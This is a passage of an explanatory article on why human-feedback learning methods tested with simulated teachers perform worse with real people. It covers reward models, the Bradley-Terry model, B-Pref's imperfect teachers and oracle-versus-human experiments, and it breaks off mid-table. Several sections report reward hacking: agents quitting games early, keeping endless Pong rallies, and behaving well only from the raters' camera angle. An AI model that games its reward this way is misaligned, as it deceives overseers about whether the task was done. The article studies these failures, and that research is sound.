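# Why human-feedback methods that work in simulated user studies disappoint in deployment

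## How machines learn from human feedback and where the feedback comes from

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system infers what people want from their ratings, comparisons or corrections, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. Much of the early work concerned games and robots. Developers of language models, the programs behind chat assistants, now use the same methods to shape how those assistants answer. Researchers usually test a new method first with a program that imitates a human teacher. They may then test it with recruited people, and some methods eventually go into products that people use for their own purposes. Performance often drops between these stages.

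### Rewards, ratings and comparisons

Human-feedback methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but a household robot has no score, and rewards that engineers write by hand tend to miss part of what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid penalties. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the reward signal without doing what its designers meant it to measure.

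An agent can learn from human feedback instead of a handwritten reward. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) distinguishes feedback that tells an agent what to do, such as a demonstration or a correction, from feedback that tells it how well it is doing. Most research on simulated and real teachers concerns the second kind, which takes two main forms. Evaluative feedback, in the narrow sense, rates one action or answer, for example as good or bad, or with three stars out of five. In a preference comparison, a person chooses the better of two actions or answers. People may give either form deliberately (explicit feedback), or a designer may infer it from their behaviour (implicit feedback), such as a facial expression or a rephrased question.

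People use rating scales differently, so one person's four stars may be another's three. Comparisons avoid this problem because people judge one behaviour directly against another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But each comparison carries little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a learner with few of them can attribute a person's choice to the wrong feature of the behaviour.

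### The reward model

An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to judge in full. The usual solution is a reward model, a learned function that predicts how good people would find a piece of behaviour. The prediction then serves as the agent's reward. Christiano and colleagues set the pattern for the modern version by running three processes at the same time. The agent practised and adjusted its policy to raise the predicted reward. The system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice and sent them to a person to compare. It also kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and each experiment with human teachers took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

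Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this scheme to language models. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. According to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers often build the reward model by taking a language model already trained on large amounts of text and replacing its final output layer with one that produces a single number. They fit that number to the comparisons, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. The reward model learns to rank pairs of answers from a particular collection, but developers then use it to steer the assistant towards answers that may lie outside that collection.

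### From a choice to a score

Fitting scores to choices requires some assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose β is 1, A scores 5 and B scores 4. The gap is 1, so the person chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. At β = 3 the probability rises to 95%, and at β = 0 it is 50%. With β = 1, scores of 105 and 104 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

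With more than two options, the model makes the probability of choosing each one proportional to exp(β × its score). Researchers call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula by assuming a person who settles for a good enough option, and whose choices therefore fall short of the best by some average amount. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann pattern is the one that adds no further assumption about the person.

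Training runs the formula backwards, adjusting the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap at β = 1 is about 1. If the raters are tired and only 60 of them pick A, the fitted gap shrinks to about 0.4, although neither answer has changed. Researchers cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether the answers are closer in quality or the raters are less reliable, because doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities the same. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, estimating β requires a calibration task on which researchers already know the true reward. Researchers usually set β to 1 instead.

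This model assumes that the reward is fixed. Lindner and El-Assady object that users learn about the system as they go, and that their energy and motivation change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly points out that Boltzmann rationality describes someone who doesn't always pick the best option, not someone who is still finding out what the best option is. To cover the second case, the paper must separately assume that the person's own estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time. The model also makes the strong assumption that one reward fits everybody. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that when raters differ, fitting one reward to all of them amounts to a hidden rule for combining their preferences.

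The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent. Independent errors average out as data accumulate, but biases that raters share do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a rater who prefers a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most raters share such a bias, more data will only reinforce the error in the reward model.

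Finally, the teacher always answers A or B. Christiano and colleagues relaxed this by letting people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 73% above to 71% and caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, however wide the gap. Some later simulated teachers include other departures of this kind.

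### Four sources of feedback

The same formula serves for feedback from very different teachers.

| Source | Who sets the goal | Who bears the cost when the system does badly | How long the teacher stays | Do researchers know the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated teacher | The researchers, in code | Nobody | As long as the experiment runs | Yes |
| Recruited participant | The researchers, through instructions | Hardly anyone | Usually one short session | Often, if the instructions define it |
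| Paid rater | The company that buys the data, through guidelines | The company and its eventual users | For the length of a job or contract | Rarely |
| Deployed user | The user | The user | As long as the user likes | No |

A simulated teacher, or oracle, typically looks up the true reward and reports whichever option scores higher, though some add noise. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) simulated 100 users, gave each a hidden set of preferences, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to generate 30 rankings per user for each of three algorithms. Such a test can show only whether an algorithm recovers preferences from a teacher whose answers follow the formula.

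There are still good reasons to start with simulated users. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) notes that human trials are slow and expensive, that people vary, and that an experiment is hard to repeat with participants who remember the last one. A simulated user can be reset between experiments. But it needs an existing solution to the problem, so it can only test methods on problems that are already solved. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help unprompted, treats its simulation results as controlled evidence of how a method behaves, not as estimates of benefit to real users.

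Recruited participants are real people, but they pursue goals that researchers give them. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which pairs of robot movements to show people, the researchers wrote task instructions that defined a correct reward. In the tabletop task, this reward penalised each point of the robot's path over electronics by 2.0 and each point over fruit or accessories by 0.1. The researchers could then measure how closely the learned reward matched the intended one. Participants who cared more about the fruit had no reason to act on that preference.

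According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, current to 2026, paid raters following detailed written instructions supply the data for the most popular language models. Developers also use judgements from other AI models, but do not publish the proportion. The distinction between raters and participants is not sharp. The contractors in the 2017 experiments were paid raters, but the researchers knew the true reward because the tasks were video games and simulated robots with their own scores.

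Users of deployed systems give feedback while trying to get an answer or a picture, and the result they get affects them. Lambert describes ChatGPT showing a user two answers side by side, chat interfaces with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the image generator Midjourney offering several pictures and recording which one the user selects. Companies may train on this feedback or use it only to compare models.

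### Two steps at which performance can fall

A method's performance can fall when people replace a simulated teacher, and fall again when the method moves from recruited or paid participants to ordinary use. Assessing these two steps requires different evidence.

When people replace a program as the teacher, the task can stay the same and the true reward stays known, so researchers can compare the two kinds of teacher directly. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, a 2023 workshop paper by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists what the program leaves out: fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding, delay, and disagreement between people. A more basic difficulty it raises is that synthetic feedback requires a known reward, which most practical uses of these methods lack.

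When a method moves from a study to ordinary use, the goal, the stakes and the length of the relationship all change together, and the known reward disappears. This makes it harder to tell whether performance dropped, and why. Ease of use also starts to matter, and *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that people may not prefer an algorithm that excels in simulation if it is cumbersome. Even among recruited people, judging a system differs from using it. In *Vignettes or Bots*, Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that a human name and a typing indicator made a chatbot seem more human to participants in vignette conditions, who did not interact with it, but had no detectable effect among participants who chatted with it.

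Researchers use the phrase "simulated user study" for different things, which blurs the two steps. Often the user is software. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, define user simulation as building an agent that mimics how a person interacts with an AI system. In one such experiment, in *PRISM-X* (2026), a language model received each human participant's profile and ranked the same four assistants that the person had ranked.

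In research on search engines, by contrast, the people are real and the need is simulated. Borlund (2003), in *The IIR evaluation model*, proposed giving participants a short cover story, such as that they will soon graduate and want to know what employers in industry are looking for. Each participant interprets the story, searches, and judges the results against it. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) uses "simulation" in another sense, for studies in which real people work with a robot in a virtual environment. A system that does well with software users has yet to be tested with real people or with needs of their own, whereas one that does well with Borlund's participants has only the second test left.

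### What counts as a disappointment

A method may learn more slowly from people than from an oracle. In 2017 experiments with simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, which at worst means collecting about twice as many judgements. On one task, the human teachers did better than the oracle. A more serious problem is that the method may also perform worse in the end. In the video game Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, while the agent trained on the oracle's comparisons eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing to judge.

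The remaining possibility is that an agent scores well on the learned reward but does the task badly. When the same team trained a reward model for the game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies. A program made those comparisons, so human error played no part. Human error did play a part in another case from 2017, recounted by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which an agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the raters' camera angle. The learned reward alone would not have exposed either failure. Finding them required checking the game's real score in Pong and looking from another viewpoint in the camera case.

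## Simulated teachers and what they leave out

Researchers in robot learning rely heavily on simulated teachers. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) surveyed 18 papers, most of them from robotics conferences held between 2020 and 2022. Thirteen used a simulated teacher, or oracle, and three of those had no human teachers. Eleven of the 18 acknowledged that people give feedback differently from an oracle, but each mentioned only one or two differences.

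### How to build a simulated teacher

Besides saving money and making experiments repeatable, a simulated teacher lets researchers change one trait at a time. Bignold and colleagues created 36 simulated users that differed only in how often they gave advice and how often the advice was right, and ran 100 experiments with each. Nobody could recruit people who differed only in these two ways. Just as importantly, researchers know the reward behind a simulated teacher's feedback, so they can train an agent on that feedback and then measure how much true reward it earns. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that researchers have no access to the reward in a person's head.

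A simulated teacher needs a way to tell which actions are correct. If the task already has a reward function, researchers can give the teacher access to it and hide it from the learner. Alternatively, they can train a separate agent on the true reward until it does the task well. The teacher then gives +1 when the learner takes the action that the trained agent would have taken, and −1 when it doesn't.

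For a simple task, a simulated teacher can be programmed as a rule. In the test problem Mountain Car, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Bignold and colleagues wrote a program that gives positive feedback whenever the car accelerates in the direction it is already moving.

Most of the oracles in Huang and colleagues' survey answered immediately and without error. One paper added a second oracle with a 32.7% error rate to represent a non-expert.

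### The imperfect teachers in B-Pref

B-Pref is a set of standard tests for methods that learn from preference comparisons. It covers two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues started from an oracle that always picks the clip with more true reward and made five imperfect versions by changing one thing at a time.

The random-choice teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, with each clip's total reward as its score and β set to 1. It often makes mistakes when the totals are close and rarely when they are far apart.

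The short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, like a person who has half forgotten the beginning. It replaces clip A's plain total with

S(A) = Σ γ^(H−t) × r(t)

where r(t) is the reward at step t, H is the number of steps and γ is 0.9. The final step counts in full, the one before it counts 90%, and so on backwards. Clips in the walking tasks last 50 steps, so the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

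Two teachers sometimes decline to choose. One skips the query if neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding. The other answers "equal" if the totals differ by less than a threshold. Both thresholds are 10% of the agent's current average reward over a stretch as long as the clip, so they rise as the agent improves.

Finally, the mistaken teacher takes the oracle's answer and reverses it with a probability of 10%.

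Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method and the newer PEBBLE, which lets the agent explore before it asks for any feedback. Both did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that skipped queries or answered "equal", but often did badly with the random-choice and mistaken teachers, which sometimes give wrong answers. *RIME* (2024) reports figures for PEBBLE with most of these teachers, but not the random-choice one. The table gives the true reward per episode for the two walking tasks and the success rate for the two robot-arm tasks.

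| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Answers "equal" on close pairs | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 10% mistakes | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| 30% mistakes | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The Hammer results varied so much from run to run that the differences among the top four rows mean little. On the other tasks, skipped queries and "equal" answers did not reduce performance, and Lee and colleagues also found that they helped on Quadruped. A plausible reason is that an oracle forced to choose between nearly identical clips exaggerates the difference between them. Short-sightedness reduced performance by 13% on Walker and barely affected it on Quadruped or Button Press. Mistakes did far more damage. At a 30% error rate, PEBBLE lost half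 its performance on Walker and four-fifths on Quadruped, even with twice as many comparisons as it received at error rates below 20%.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains why reversed answers are so harmful. A random-choice teacher errs mainly on close calls. A mistaken teacher gets easy and hard comparisons wrong equally often, and no reward function can account for its errors on the easy ones. Christiano and colleagues allowed for errors by assuming a 10% chance that an answer was random. A similar allowance brought only marginal gains in B-Pref. In the *RIME* experiments with 30% mistakes, PEBBLE scored 425 on Walker with the allowance and 431 without it.

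Filtering the answers works better. The RIME algorithm discards answers to which its reward model assigns a very low probability and reverses those with the lowest. When 30% of the answers were wrong, it scored 741 on Walker and succeeded 80% of the time on Button Press.

B-Pref's 10% error rate may be too low. In *RIME*, five students without robotics training compared clips of a simulated robot learning backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward written by experts. The students may have had a different idea of a good backflip, so not every disagreement is necessarily a mistake. Replacing scripted teachers with people also doesn't always reduce performance much. The method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with people.

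### Mistakes that follow a pattern

B-Pref's mistaken teacher is equally likely to err on every pair, whereas people probably err more on pairs that are hard to judge. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) built teachers whose errors depend on the content of the clips. Some err more when the two clips look alike. Others err when the robot's joints push much harder in one clip than in the other, or on the pairs the reward model is least certain about. The researchers also combined these conditions. They set the overall error rate at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and trained agents with the RIME algorithm.

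At the 10% rate, patterned mistakes did more harm than evenly spread ones in 83% of cases. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the agent scored 473 when 30% mistakes were spread evenly, but only 182 when the same share fell on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain. Some patterns did less harm than evenly spread mistakes. On Walker, the agent scored 625 with mistakes tied to joint force, compared with 363 with evenly spread ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can easily detect errors that all involve large forces.

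An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the errors fall. In another of their experiments, a small vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) was the teacher for CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The model chose wrongly in 46% of comparisons, barely better than a coin toss. The agent still learned, scoring −201, because most of the errors were in comparisons of nearly identical images. When errors occurred at the same rate but were spread evenly, the agent failed completely, scoring −2,237.

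### Seven characteristics of human advice

All the flaws that B-Pref simulates concern the answer to a single query. A person teaching an agent over time may also answer late, stop answering or change their mind about the goal. Bignold and colleagues list seven characteristics of human advice and suggest ways to simulate those that their experiment left out.

| Characteristic | Meaning | How a program can imitate it |
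|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the advice suits the situation | Give wrong advice with a set probability |
| Availability | Whether the adviser responds at all, and in time | Stay silent with a set probability |
| Concept drift | The aims of adviser and agent move apart over time | Change the relative importance of the goals during training |
| Reward bias | A preference for praising or for criticising | Make one kind of feedback more likely |
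| Cognitive bias | Preconceptions about the agent and the task | Use a partly trained agent as the adviser |
| Knowledge level | How broad or deep the adviser's knowledge is | Restrict advice to part of the environment |
| Latency | The time before advice arrives | Delay the feedback with a set probability |

The 36 simulated users in the Mountain Car experiment varied only in accuracy and availability, each set to one of six levels from 0% to 100%. Performance fell quickly as accuracy declined, with the largest drop at 40%, where most of the advice was wrong. The agent treated the teacher's rewards the same as rewards from the task, so it had no way to recover from persistently bad advice. When advice was accurate, low availability was enough to speed up learning a great deal, and further increases helped less and less.

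Concept drift is the hardest of the seven to fit into the usual methods. Every teacher in B-Pref keeps the same reward from the first query to the last. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* observes that even research that models people's uncertainty and errors has assumed that their way of acting stays fixed.

### Five measures of a teacher's behaviour

Huang and colleagues took a further step and measured some of these characteristics in people. They studied feedback that consists only of praise (+1) and criticism (−1). A response counts towards an action if it arrives between the start of the action and one second after its end. If a teacher responds several times, the majority decides. For a run of N actions, the five measures are:

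- Frequency = actions that received feedback / N
- Delay = the average time from the start of the latest action to the response
- Accuracy = actions that received correct feedback / N, where "correct" means praise for the optimal action or criticism of any other
- Strictness = ½ × (average rank of praised actions + average of (1 − rank) over criticised actions), where rank runs from 0 for the worst possible action to 1 for the best
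- Bias = ½ + ½ × (praised actions / N − optimal actions / N)

Suppose a robot takes ten actions, six of them optimal. The teacher praises five of the optimal actions and one bad one, criticises one bad action, and ignores the other three. Frequency is 0.7 because seven of the ten actions received feedback, and accuracy is 0.6 because six of the ten received the right feedback.

The bias depends on how one reads the paper. Its formula divides the six praised actions by all ten, giving 0.6, which equals the share of optimal actions, so the bias is a neutral 0.5. The text instead describes the fraction of *feedback* that was positive, which is six out of seven. On that reading the bias is ½ + ½ × (0.857 − 0.6), or about 0.63, a slight leaning towards praise. The results differ because only the formula counts actions that received no feedback. Under the formula, a teacher who never responded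 to these ten actions would score 0.2, the same as one strongly inclined to criticise. Silence also lowers the accuracy score, so this teacher scores only 0.6 despite being right in six of seven responses, or 86%.

A different problem with the strictness formula is that it can give a strict teacher and a lenient one the same score. Suppose a robot takes five possible actions, ranked 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, equally often. A strict teacher who praises only the best and criticises the other four scores ½ × (1 + 0.625), or about 0.81. A lenient teacher who criticises only the worst and praises the rest scores ½ × (0.625 + 1), which is the same. The formula measures how well a teacher separates better actions from worse ones, but not how good an action must be to earn praise.

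Huang and colleagues tested which traits affect learning by altering an oracle one trait at a time in a simple game where a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger. The agent learned from both the game's reward and the oracle's praise and criticism. It learned more slowly when feedback was rarer, later or less accurate. Leniency did more harm, because as the oracle praised lower-ranked actions, performance declined until the agent could not learn the task at all. Bias had more varied effects in the first 250 of the 2,000 episodes, but made little difference in the end unless the oracle never criticised anything.

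The researchers then asked people recruited on a university campus to praise or criticise a robot arm as it replayed recorded attempts to lower a cup over a small rolling robot. They analysed feedback from 22 people. About half did not respond to every action, and all took time to respond. About 90% leaned slightly towards praise. Huang and colleagues suggest that people see several acceptable ways to do a task, whereas an oracle recognises only one, and that people may also want to be kind to the robot.

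Asking people to describe their own teaching is not a reliable way to build a better oracle. When participants adjusted a simulated teacher to behave as they had, seven set its delay at 0.01 seconds or less, faster than any human reaction, and eight set its accuracy at 99% or higher. Their settings for bias correlated with their actual bias (ρ = 0.63), but the researchers found no significant correlation for delay, strictness or accuracy. One participant also described growing less tolerant of errors as the robot seemed to improve, which the five measures do not capture. The study shows that people depart from the oracle in several ways at once, but not how much this harms learning, because the researchers did not train an agent on the participants' feedback.

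### When a wrong model of the teacher matters

A learner has to assume something about how its teacher behaves, and the assumption will always be partly wrong. Most of the theory about the effects of such errors covers learning from demonstrations, where a system infers a reward from what a person does. That theory applies to ratings and comparisons only by analogy.

In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can walk to a small reward nearby or a large one further off, but looks only a few steps ahead and so goes to the small one. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the person did much more harm than irrationality that the learner modelled correctly.

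*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic and an optimistic answer on how wrong the human model can be before the learned reward becomes useless. The pessimistic answer is a theorem about tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but whose demonstrations lead the learner to infer a reward with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. However, this person must have an odd preference for precisely the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

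The optimistic answer requires behaviour to respond to rewards in an orderly way. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The formal condition is strong log-concavity, and under it

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between person and model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks, but the predicted pattern appeared in tests with several simulated biases.

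The same pattern appeared with human data. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which they often misjudged gravity and crashed. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then moved the learner's model of the players step by step from a near-perfect player towards the imitation. The reward error shrank as the model improved.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers that define the two rewards, but close numbers can still imply opposite behaviour. For example, a reward of 0.001 for turning left is numerically close to a penalty of 0.001, but the penalty discourages turning left. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that equals zero only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

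By this standard, the results are much worse. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, arbitrarily small departures from the model can produce large errors. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how the environment responds to actions, the error can reach about 0.5, at which point the learned and true rewards have almost nothing in common. A wrong value of β does no harm, because it only rescales the reward and doesn't change the ranking of policies. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that it is also much safer to assume a noisy person than one who always acts optimally.

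These worst-case results prove that the inference goes badly wrong for some reward, but not that it will in a typical task. Skalse and Abate note that narrowing the range of possible rewards might avoid some of the failures. B-Pref's short-sighted teacher also weighs moments in time differently than the learner assumes, yet PEBBLE performed only slightly worse with it. Walking may tolerate this mismatch because the end of a clip looks much like the beginning.

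One remedy is to learn the person's flaws from data along with the reward, but this is difficult. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that if a system learns both from the same behaviour and favours the simplest overall explanation, some of the explanations open to it will be badly wrong. The system therefore needs further information about how people behave from another source.

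### Invented flaws

Lindner and El-Assady criticise B-Pref because the flaws it gives its simulated teachers are not based on data about people or on research into cognitive biases. They argue that a realistic model would also have to vary with the person and the setting. A doctor may judge an AI system's output more carefully than the average user of a phone assistant, and a novice who could not demonstrate a task might still judge attempts at it competently through a suitable interface.

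Defenders of simulation do not claim that it replaces people. Bignold and colleagues recommend it for preliminary tests, and human trials once the agent is complete or stable. Lee and colleagues concede that perhaps none of their imperfect teachers matches real behaviour exactly, and suggest combining several flaws in one teacher. Lindner and El-Assady call B-Pref a promising step, and hope that with better models, researchers will not need a user study for every small change to an algorithm.

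But even a preliminary test has to pick out the right methods, and invented flaws can favour the wrong ones. RIME clearly beat its rivals on Walker and Quadruped in its developers' own tests, where mistakes were spread evenly. When Li and colleagues tried various patterns of mistakes, methods that made no attempt to filter errors beat RIME in 63% of cases on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. These patterns are also invented, and Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to find out how often non-experts make such mistakes.

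*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses B-Pref's simulated teachers, adapted to a setting in which the teacher approves or rejects single clips. When researchers add human teachers, they sometimes fill the role themselves, as in *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting goals. Two of its developers each answered 200 queries in under half an hour, one favouring fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. The paper acknowledges that teachers who know the task and the method can show only that learning from people is feasible, not how non-experts would behave.

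## The same task taught by a program and by people

The most direct way to see what simulated teachers leave out is to replace the program with people while keeping the task and the learning algorithm the same. Many researchers skip this step. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024, which found that developers had tested fewer than half of their algorithms on people other than themselves.

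### Simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2017. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, using either 700 human comparisons or 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from an oracle, which let them estimate how efficient people were. In the worst case, 700 human comparisons were about as useful as 350 from the oracle.

On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, people clearly did better than the oracle. The researchers had told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to consider speed only to break ties. Rewarding a useful intermediate step like this is called reward shaping. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

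The human curve for each task is a single run, whereas each oracle curve averages five. Reinforcement learning varies too much between runs for a single run to establish a small difference. One of the researchers gave the feedback on two tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. Contractors taught the other six without knowing the tasks or the algorithm, but they had a written guide to good behaviour. For the one-legged Hopper, their instructions were to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to break ties by the centre's height.

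### Atari games

The same team tested human feedback on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. On most games, it worked about as well as the same number of oracle comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest the shortfall may come from labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, or irregular working hours, which concentrated the feedback in narrow parts of the game. Human feedback worked better than the oracle on Enduro, a racing game. An agent that drives at random seldom overtakes, so it learns little from the score, but people also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

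A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on nine games. The agents began by imitating an expert's recorded play, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. Agents trained on people's comparisons did better than those trained on the oracle's only on Beamrider. They did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about equally well on most of the rest.

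Ibarz and colleagues also tried to explain the difference. When the teacher is an oracle, a poor score means that either the reward model failed to fit the comparisons or the agent failed to maximize the learned reward. When the teachers are human, it can also mean that they answered wrongly or wanted something other than a high game score. To estimate the effect of wrong answers, the researchers made the oracle err at random. Random errors at the contractors' own rate, between 5% and 10%, did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

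In Breakout and Pong, the main problem was that the contractors valued hitting the ball more than scoring points. The agent therefore sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this feedback trapped it in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

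Rewarding intermediate steps helped on Ant and Enduro but made results worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. On Ant, the researchers chose the intermediate step themselves and described it to the raters.

The split between wrong answers and different aims is only approximate. Ibarz and colleagues simulated random errors, but later experiments by Li and colleagues found that errors concentrated on certain kinds of clips usually do more damage than random ones. The oracle also labelled new clips after every round of training, whereas people labelled them about every six hours, or once in 12 rounds. The agents with human teachers therefore spent longer pursuing an outdated reward.

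### Praise, criticism and silence in Pac-Man

In 2015, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, took a method that earlier researchers had tested only with an oracle and tried it with 26 volunteers. The method, policy shaping, treats feedback as a judgement of the action just taken. If Δ is the number of times a teacher has praised an action in a given situation minus the number of times the teacher has criticised it, then

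P(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the assumed probability that a single judgement is correct. The researchers set C to 0.7, so one instance of praise gives a probability of 70%, two give 84% and three give 93%. The agent combines these probabilities with what it learns from playing.

All the teachers, including the oracle, judged the same recorded games of Pac-Man. The volunteers first judged two five-minute videos without being told what silence would mean. The researchers then told half of them that silence would mean Pac-Man had made no mistake, and the other half that it would mean Pac-Man could have done better. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same two videos, which hid the repetition.

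The scores below are averages over the first 1,000 games of learning. Every agent eventually mastered both boards, so the scores reflect how quickly it learned.

| Teacher | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no guidance on silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

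People given no guidance about silence improved the score by twice as much as the oracle on the first board and by more than three times as much on the second, although Cederborg and colleagues had expected the oracle to be the better teacher. The oracle was based on a single winning strategy and criticised any action that departed from it, even one that was part of another winning strategy, whereas people could approve of several strategies. An oracle that compares total rewards, like those in B-Pref, does not have this flaw, so the result reflects how the researchers built the oracle as much as it reflects human teaching.

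A few sentences of instruction removed most of the human advantage. People told that silence would count as approval gave feedback about as useful as the oracle's. Their new instructions also told them to criticise whenever Pac-Man could have done better and to praise only when they were sure it had taken the best action. Both groups received their new instructions late in the session, so tiredness or practice may have affected the scores, but neither can easily explain the difference between the groups.

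The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, so the researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Treating silence as praise sped up learning, even when the teachers had been told that silence would mean "bad". This may reveal little about what people mean by silence, because the recorded games were much better than random play, and even praising every recorded action worked better than criticizing every one.

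### Crowdworkers and scripted labels

The largest comparison is *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which used about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers compared clips from existing collections of recorded behaviour, and a scripted teacher supplied labels based on the true reward. The researchers fitted reward models to each set of labels, then trained agents on the recordings, with no further practice.

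The table gives average scores over nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are standard algorithms for learning from recordings. The simple reward model scores each moment separately, while the transformer can also use earlier moments and give some moments more weight than others.

| Algorithm | Reward model | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
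|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | 73.7 | 73.3 |
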